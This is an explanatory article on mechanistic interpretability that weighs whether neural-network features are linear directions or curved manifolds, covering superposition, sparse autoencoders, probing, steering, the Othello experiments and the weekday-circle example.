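# The linear representation hypothesis and feature manifolds: are concepts in neural networks directions or curved shapes?

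## Activation space, features and manifolds: the background

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network's internal state while it runs is a sum of a few features, each of them a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

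A competing proposal is that some features form curved shapes, called manifolds. The seven days of the week, for instance, might sit around a circle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, disagree about which description is right and about what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues tie features to directions, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, which allows curved shapes.

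### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list over a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas. The space of possible activation vectors is called activation space.

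Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer builds its activation vectors by addition. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the vector after layer ℓ as

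h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They also pointed out that its individual coordinates have no special standing. If one rotates the whole space, and rotates every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Anyone looking for meaning in the residual stream therefore has to consider directions and shapes that cut across the coordinates.

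A direction is a vector of length 1. To find how far an activation vector h extends along a direction v, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the dot product, v·h. Dividing the dot product of any two vectors by both their lengths gives their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers used it in the classic demonstration of meaningful directions, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They took the answer to be the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger test, so the method works less generally than the classic example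 suggests.

### Reading, steering and patching

Most of the evidence in this field comes from three operations, the simplest of which is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network holds. A researcher collects many activation vectors h, labels each with the property of interest, such as past or present tense, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b predicts the label. Alain and Bengio found that classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers.

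A successful probe shows that a property can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues make this distinction central to their survey, arguing that showing a representation forms takes different evidence from showing that later computation depends on it. To show that dependence, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch what happens.

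Steering does this by adding a vector while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed its strength at ten times the normal maximum, and the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge. Steering can also move an activation from a point a to a point b. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write the usual straight path as (1 − t)a + tb, for t from 0 to 1.

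In activation patching, the replacement comes from a different run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say the technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation vector at one layer and token with the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector carried enough information to change it, and if the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

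### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but language models seem to need far more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model represents features as directions that are only nearly at right angles, so it can fit in more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed in their toy-model paper how this can arise in training. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

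This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, so a fully active feature also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A network can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because false readings then seldom add together, and a threshold can remove the small ones.

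The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Still, 100 dimensions cannot hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another, although Beckmann and Queloz repeat an estimate that they can. The Welch bound, a standard result in coding theory, implies that at least one pair among so many vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or more in absolute value, which puts that pair about six degrees or more off the perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01.

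Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but neurons can also develop this behavior when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

If superposition does occur, then finding the features means separating many overlapping directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a version with two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each dictionary entry, or latent:

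f_i = ReLU(w_i·(x − b) + c_i)

Here w_i, b and c_i are learned, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

The vector d_i is the dictionary direction of latent i. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

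The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but almost no small adjustment changes that number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Barez and colleagues also explain that dictionary directions normally have length 1 because the SAE could otherwise shrink every f_i and lengthen every d_i to compensate, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

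Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Many of the resulting latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons. However, an SAE of this kind represents every activation vector as a sum of directions, whatever the shape of the data. If the vectors lie on a curve, the SAE will approximate it with several directions, so finding directions is not evidence that the model has no curve.

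### Manifolds and their two dimensions

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close. The Earth's surface is one, and so is a circle, because a short enough piece of a circle is almost a straight line. Quanta Magazine's *What Is a Manifold?* (2025) traces the idea to the mathematician Bernhard Riemann in the mid-19th century.

A manifold has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, a distinction neuroscientists drew before interpretability researchers did. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the manifold occupies. A ring has intrinsic dimension one because a single angle locates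 any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if it lies flat and three or more if it bends out of the plane. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings from mice in which the activity of head-direction cells formed a ring, with each position on the ring corresponding to a direction the animal faced. The ring was twisted, so its embedding dimension was much higher than one.

Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Researchers then count the components needed to reach some share of the total variance, often between 80% and 99%. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across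 a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, warn that this count can greatly overestimate the intrinsic dimension of a curved manifold, because it measures the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages traced a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, but it took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance. A linear probe can be almost perfect even when the representation is curved, and here a single probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

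### Seven weekdays on a circle

The word "linear" causes much of the confusion in this debate because it can describe either the shape of a representation or the space that contains it. A circle, for example, is curved but lies in a flat two-dimensional plane, and two linear probes can locate any point on it, one returning the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. It therefore counts as a linear representation if "linear" refers to the space, but not if it refers to the shape.

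Suppose a model places the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with day k at the angle 2πk/7 and Monday as day 0. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). This is an idealized version of the weekday circle that Wurgaft and colleagues credit Engels and colleagues (2024) with finding in a real model.

Each day can have its own linear probe. Projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the others, so a threshold of 0.8 always identifies Monday, and the same method works for the other six days. A researcher who checked only the accuracy of these seven probes would find seven directions and could miss the circle, which shows up in the angles between them. No linear probe can return the day's number from 0 to 6, because any linear reading taken around a circle rises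 and then falls again.

If two days are separated by an angle θ, the midpoint of the straight line between them has squared length (1 + cos θ)/2 = cos²(θ/2), so its distance from the centre is cos(θ/2).

| Days apart | Angle θ | Cosine similarity | Length of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.22 |

Every weekday is at distance 1 from the centre. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is still close to the circle, at distance 0.90, but the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is most of the way to the centre. Its direction is exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the probes for those two days would each return only 0.20 there, compared with 0.90 at the point halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday. A straight steering path from Monday to Thursday therefore leaves the circle, while a path along the arc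 passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

If the seven days were instead unrelated directions, all at right angles to one another, every pair would have a cosine similarity of 0 and a midpoint of length 0.71, and Tuesday and Thursday would be equally far from Monday.

Researchers interpret this geometry in five ways. Some hold that each feature is a single direction. Others accept features that span several dimensions, as the weekday circle does, but hold that features still add together. A third group treats the curved shape as the basic unit and dictionary directions as pieces of it. A fourth holds that the shapes merely reflect the statistics of the training data, while discrete units carry out the model's computation. A fifth group considers the linear representation hypothesis false, or too vague to test.

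## The view that each feature is a single direction

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions began with the king − man + woman analogy, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. The analogy works if the vector from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". If adding one fixed vector turns any male word into its female counterpart, that vector is a good candidate for the model's representation of gender, and a single number gives a word's position along it.

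Elhage and colleagues made this into a general definition in 2022. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction W_i and the network represents several features at once by adding them up:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + …

Here x_i is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any one input. The features can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text, but the map from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear.

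Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition mixes up two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number x_i describes its state. The other is that features add and scale, so that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors. A circular arrangement of the days of the week contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second. The view in this section includes both claims, and its strong form applies them to every feature a network uses.

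The first claim comes partly from how Elhage and colleagues defined a feature. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A neuron outputs one number, so anything that meets this definition is one-dimensional. They treated the definition as tentative, and their argument that features are directions rests mainly on how networks compute.

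### Why directions suit a neural network

A neuron takes the dot product of its input with a list of weights, so its output grows as the input becomes more similar to those weights. In an MLP, the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its output and adds the result to the residual stream. The simplest way for a layer to represent a feature is therefore to add more or less of one direction.

Directions are also easy to read. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single dot product. Decoding a feature stored non-linearly would take at least one more step.

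The third argument of Elhage and colleagues is that a shared direction lets a network apply what it learns from some words to others. Suppose a network represents "plural" as one direction and learns from common nouns that plural subjects take "are". The rule then works immediately for any rare noun whose vector contains that direction. If every plural noun had its own unrelated position, the network would have to learn the rule again for each one.

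These arguments are about efficiency, so they allow for exceptions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can store information non-linearly and recover it. They think this is generally inefficient, but only experiments can show whether trained networks do it.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known success of the hypothesis involves the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They needed non-linear probes to reconstruct the position of the discs well from its activations. Linear probes for black and white discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, according to Lee and colleagues.

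This looked like a counterexample, since the network was tracking the board but did not seem to represent it with directions. If the linear representation hypothesis was right, the network had to represent some other description of the board linearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found one by training linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). The probes reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

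Simple algebra shows why the first probes could fail while the second succeeded. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe for black could still fail on a network that has a direction for each.

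The episode is strong evidence because the hypothesis implied a result before anyone had observed it. It also shows that a failed linear probe does not refute the hypothesis, since a probe for different features might succeed. Critics regard this as a weakness. Olah adds in *Circuits Updates* that evidence from probes and steering mainly supports the claim that features combine by addition, because a probe can also succeed on one part of a multidimensional feature, as the seven weekday probes did on the circle.

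### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers used "linear" in three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

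They connected these senses by looking at the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final vector λ(x). Each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). This rule is called softmax. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

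If the difference vectors for all male-female pairs point in the same direction, g, then the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ(x)·g. This makes g a linear probe for the gender of the next word, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense.

Steering may need a vector other than the gender direction g. Suppose we want to raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi", the French word for king, over "king". The vector we add must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the English-French direction and with the direction of every other concept that can vary independently of gender. The direction g meets these conditions only if it is perpendicular to all those other directions.

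However, training does not determine these angles. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse leaves all the dot products λ(x)·γ(y) unchanged. The model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between its word vectors can change, so ordinary cosine similarity between two concepts has no guaranteed meaning here.

Park and colleagues responded by replacing the dot product with what they call a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles by definition. They assumed that such concepts are also statistically unrelated across the vocabulary, and arrived at the formula

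⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. With this inner product, one vector per concept serves all three purposes. To steer, one converts the direction g into Cov(γ)⁻¹g and adds that to λ(x). The formula is one of a family that would meet the requirements, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, countries and their capitals, and pairs of languages. For each concept, they compared the difference vectors of matching word pairs with those of 100,000 random pairs. The vectors from matching pairs lined up substantially better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not.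 To test steering, they gave the model the words "Long live the" and added the gender vector. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.4, "king" was no longer in the top five.

Twenty-two of the 27 concepts came from the Big Analogy Test Set, the larger test on which GloVe word vectors did poorly. Both results can hold because the criteria differ. An analogy counts as correct only if the right word is the nearest of all the candidates, whereas Park and colleagues tested whether difference vectors were better aligned than chance. A shared gender direction can exist and still be too imprecise to make "queen" the nearest word every time.

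They also found that most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, but this finding is weaker than it appears. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to more than 900 concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the follow-up's analysis with nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated objects, and found the same geometry, even when the word vectors were random and untrained. Joy and sadness also came out nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

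This happens partly because the inverse covariance matrix spreads the word vectors out as evenly as possible, and partly because random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway in a space as large as that of Google's Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. Related concepts in the LLaMA-2 experiment did depart from right angles, but some of that is automatic too, because two difference vectors that start from the same word have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even when all the word vectors are random and perpendicular.

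Right angles between vectors are therefore poor evidence that a model has organized its concepts. Parallel differences are much better evidence, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are very unlikely to line up by chance.

### Why training favours parallel differences

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how these parallel differences arise. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Often the preceding text completely determines a concept. After "Her Majesty the", the ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "queen" should be close to zero. Under the softmax rule, this ratio is exp(−λ·Δ), where Δ is γ(queen) − γ(king). It approaches zero as λ·Δ grows but never reaches it, so training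 keeps making Δ longer.

Now let w_1 be the final vector for a text that calls for a female word and w_0 the vector for one that calls for a male word. In simplified form, the loss for one pair of words is

exp(−w_1·Δ) + exp(w_0·Δ)

Gradient descent reduces this loss in small steps, each of which adds some amount of w_1 to Δ and subtracts some amount of w_0. The vectors w_1 and w_0 are the same for every pair, whether it is "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The pairs may start with very different values of Δ, but the starting values matter less as Δ grows. Jiang and colleagues proved that all the difference vectors approach the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1 in the limit.

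In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The similarities in LLaMA-2 were well below that, although the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passage aligned better with the matching difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated concepts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the complexity of natural language. Although their paper supports the linear representation hypothesis, they also suggest that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional.

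Their theorem and those of Park and colleagues cover only concepts with two values, such as male and female. Two points always lie on a line, so the open question here is whether the lines for different word pairs are parallel. Neither paper's proofs can show whether a concept with seven values, such as the day of the week, forms a line, a circle or seven unrelated directions.

The proofs also apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. The softmax rule acts directly on the final vector, but a vector in an earlier layer first passes through more attention and MLP steps. Much of the experimental evidence comes from those earlier layers. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle of a network and get worse towards the end. The case for directions in earlier layers therefore depends on experiments and the efficiency arguments.

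Linearity also depends on the training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarize, studied two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive. This could be because parallel differences emerge gradually during training, as in the theory of Jiang and colleagues, and rare pairs provide fewer examples for aligning them. The result is a problem for the claim that every feature is a direction, since a model may well be able to correctly name a company's chief executive without representing the relation linearly.

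### How many directions fit

Even if superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, the rest of the network still has to distinguish the features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions the layer needs for this.

They distinguish between representing features linearly, which means adding up their directions, and reading them linearly, which means recovering each one with a dot product. Let a_i be the direction of feature i and b_i the probe that reads it. Applying the probe to the activation vector h gives

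b_i·h = x_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ x_j (b_i·a_j), with the sum over all j other than i

The first term is the correct reading if b_i·a_i equals 1, and the sum is interference from other features. Suppose at most k features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If every product b_i·a_j with j ≠ i is smaller than ε/k in magnitude, the total interference is smaller than ε in magnitude.

Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of roughly 1/√d, so keeping them below ε/k requires d to be proportional to k². The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, so the total number of features, m, adds only a factor of log m. About k² log m dimensions are therefore enough.

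Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better. The products b_i·a_j form a matrix of rank at most d, with values near 1 on its diagonal. If d is too small, such a matrix must have many large values off the diagonal, so some probe picks up substantial interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates exactly those k features produces an error larger than ε.

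A non-linear decoder needs far fewer dimensions. It can search through the combinations of features that would produce the observed vector and choose the one with the smallest total strength. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for this. With 20 active features out of a million, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give the following numbers:

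| How the network reads features | Formula | Dimensions for k = 20, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linearly, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 220 |
| Linearly, proved minimum | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 1,440 |
| Linearly, sufficient | k² log m | about 5,500 |

The constant factors can be large. With an allowed error of ε = 0.5, the random construction in the proof needs about 88,000 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA-2. But that many dimensions are enough for every possible input, including those where all the interference adds up. Usually most of it cancels out. If 20 fully active features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical false reading is about 0.07 and the largest among a million features is about a third, so a threshold of one half would usually still separate active features from inactive ones.

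The theorem therefore supports the one-dimensional view on capacity, since a layer can hold far more readable features than it has dimensions. It also implies that two features can have almost the same direction and still be easy to tell apart, if each one's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other's direction. This requires long vectors and can't happen if all the directions and probes have a length close to 1. A small angle between two features therefore does not prove that they interfere.

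### Predicting a model's mistakes from angles

In some tasks, small angles do go together with mistakes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, started from the idea that networks decode superposed features imperfectly. If so, a model should fail more often when a task combines concepts whose vectors are close together. For a task involving n vectors, they defined its compositional interference as

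CI = max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(a_i, a_j)|, with the sum over all j other than i

They estimated the vectors from examples of each concept on its own, so they could predict failures without running the model on the combined task.

The first experiment used small transformers trained on only some of the possible commands in SCAN, an artificial language with words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". The models were less accurate on test commands with high interference. Ranking commands by interference predicted errors significantly better than chance for every model whose overall accuracy was between 20% and 99%.

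Lu and colleagues then tested questions that require two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions where the model could answer both parts separately. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B was −0.855, and two other models showed similarly strong relationships. In a third experiment, interference between a fact in English and a target language predicted which facts each of three models would get wrong in that language, except for Chinese in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that this model learned enough Chinese to store facts in it directly.

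These results suggest that the directions are more than a convenient way to describe activations, although the evidence is correlational. The method may not extend to broader abilities. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) used probes to find features for individual skills in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested whether these features predicted which pairs of skills would interfere. None of the eight tests on new pairs was significant, and the rank correlation across 24 pairs was only −0.16. The sample was small, and the probes may have missed the relevant information.

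In the language experiment, Lu and colleagues represented Spanish with a set of directions rather than a single one, using enough to capture 99% of the variance in the model's activations on Spanish text. They treat Spanish as a collection of features, each encoding a different aspect of the language. This keeps every feature one-dimensional, but it leaves open when a group of directions should count as many features or as one.

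## The view that features can span several dimensions and still add

One way to deal with a group of directions like the one for Spanish is to keep the linear representation hypothesis's idea that representations are sums of features, but let each feature have several dimensions. On this view, the weekday circle is a single two-dimensional feature, which a model adds to its other features as it would add a direction.

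Chris Olah and Josh Batson suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that real features might lie on a manifold, where nearby features respond to similar inputs. Their earlier toy models of superposition had assumed separate features.

Their example was the orientation of a curve in a picture, which can take any value around a circle. Cammarata and colleagues found in *Curve Detectors* that one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, has ten neurons that each respond most strongly to curves of one orientation, and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Together the ten neurons cover every orientation. A network could instead represent orientation with one neuron whose output is the angle, or with two neurons that output the angle's sine and cosine.

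### A toy model with features around a circle

Olah and Batson wanted to know whether networks always break a manifold into units like these. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but placed a large number of features at equal spacing around a circle. For each data point they picked a random angle θ and a magnitude m, and activated the features near θ. The feature at angle φ has the strength

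x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ ℓπ/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how precisely the network has to locate the input on the circle. When ℓ is 1, each feature is active for inputs up to 90 degrees away on either side. When ℓ is 1/3, it is active only up to 30 degrees away, and an input 20 degrees away activates it at half strength.

At ℓ = 1, an unbroken circle works perfectly. The network can store the input in two dimensions as the point m(cos θ, sin θ). The dot product of this point with the direction at angle φ is m cos(φ − θ), and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives exactly x_φ. At smaller length scales, the same method makes every feature respond too broadly. With ℓ = 1/3, a feature 45 degrees from the input should be off, but a flat circle would give it a value of 0.71m. To do much better, the network has to bend the circle through more dimensions or break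 it into pieces.

Olah and Batson reported that a feature manifold can break into pieces, even though nothing in the data marks where the pieces should begin or end. They called this "emergent discretization" and wondered whether it is what researchers mean by "features". They described the results as extremely preliminary. At the smallest length scale, the pieces may have formed because training got stuck in a poor solution.

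Gurnee and colleagues later found that they could describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku either as a position on one continuous curve or as the joint activity of ten dictionary features, each active over its own range of counts.

### Addition and scaling

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah proposed using the word "linear" only for the claim that features add and scale. By this definition, feature vectors sum ("composition as addition"), and making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without changing its direction ("intensity as scaling").

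*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a definition of this kind, which in simplified notation is

h = ρ_1 v_1 + ρ_2 v_2 + ρ_3 v_3 + …

Here ρ_i is how strongly feature i is present, and is zero or positive, while v_i can vary with the input. For the weekday feature, v_i would be (1, 0) for Monday and (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday. If v_i is the same for every input, feature i is an ordinary direction, so the older formula is a special case.

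The scaling condition restricts the shapes that a feature can form. For any point v on a feature's manifold, the vectors ρv with ρ ≥ 0 form a ray from the origin and share one meaning at different strengths. Together, the rays through all such points form a cone with its tip at zero, where the feature is absent, though a constant offset can move the tip elsewhere. Since moving along a ray doesn't change the meaning, any change of meaning has to change the vector's direction.

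If the weekday circle is flat and centred on the origin, this cone is a plane, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the strength. If the circle is instead one unit above the origin in a third dimension, the rays form an ordinary cone. Monday at strength ρ is ρ(1, 0, 1) and Tuesday is ρ(0.62, 0.78, 1). Raising the circle also makes all the days more similar to one another. For example, the cosine similarity of Monday and Thursday rises from −0.90 to 0.05.

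The condition excludes some representations that look linear. Suppose a model stored years as lengths along one direction, with the year 2000 twice as far out as the year 1000. The two years would be on the same ray, so they would have to be the same meaning at two strengths. This problem disappears if the line of years does not pass through the origin. If year t is at the point (1, t), every year has its own angle, and scaling the vector does not change the ratio of its coordinates, which gives the year. A quantity that varies along a straight line can therefore be a two-dimensional feature in Olah's sense.

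The addition condition holds if each manifold is perpendicular, or almost perpendicular, to all other features. Points within a manifold cannot all be perpendicular to each other, because neighbouring points are nearly parallel by definition, yet the model may need to distinguish them. Olah suspected that models do this by bending manifolds through more dimensions than their basic shape requires. If so, a researcher who sees a clean circle in the first few principal components and dismisses the remaining components as noise could be discarding part of the feature.

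Olah considers these two conditions much more important than the number of dimensions. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change. For example, a linear probe for Tuesday still works because it picks out a ray along which the meaning is fixed. But if features don't add and scale, researchers have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

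### When several dimensions belong to one feature

Olah's conditions allow multidimensional features but don't include a test for whether two dimensions belong to the same feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues proposed a statistical test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input in the set where the feature is active. Across many inputs, these numbers form a cloud of points in d dimensions. The feature is reducible if the cloud can be rotated and shifted, and its coordinates divided into two groups, a and b, in a way that produces one of two results.

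The first is that a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable. The second is that the cloud is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1

Here w is the share of inputs in the part where b is zero, and δ(b) is a distribution with all its probability at b = 0. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

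Real activations are too noisy to satisfy these equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations

where I is mutual information, the amount that one learns about b by knowing a. It is zero when the two are independent, so despite the name, a low index means that the feature is easy to separate. The ε-mixture index is

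M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]), over all v and c

The mixture index is the largest share of the points that a thin band can contain. The vector v and the offset c determine where the band lies, and ε sets its thickness relative to the spread of the data. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1. A high mixture index means that on many inputs the feature barely uses one of its dimensions. An irreducible feature should therefore have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

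### Dog breeds, coordinates and weekdays

Engels and colleagues give "breed of dog" as a possible mixture. Suppose there are 100 equally common breeds, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others. The coordinate along the beagle direction is zero for the 99 other breeds, so a thin band around zero contains 99% of the points and the mixture index is at least 0.99. The feature can be split into one-dimensional features that never occur together.

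Latitude and longitude always occur together, so they are not a mixture. But Engels and colleagues treat them as two features because they are independent, meaning that a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude. The coordinates of real places are less independent than this. For example, a city at 50 degrees west is probably in Brazil, and so probably south of the equator. Whether location counts as one feature or two therefore depends partly on which places are in the data.

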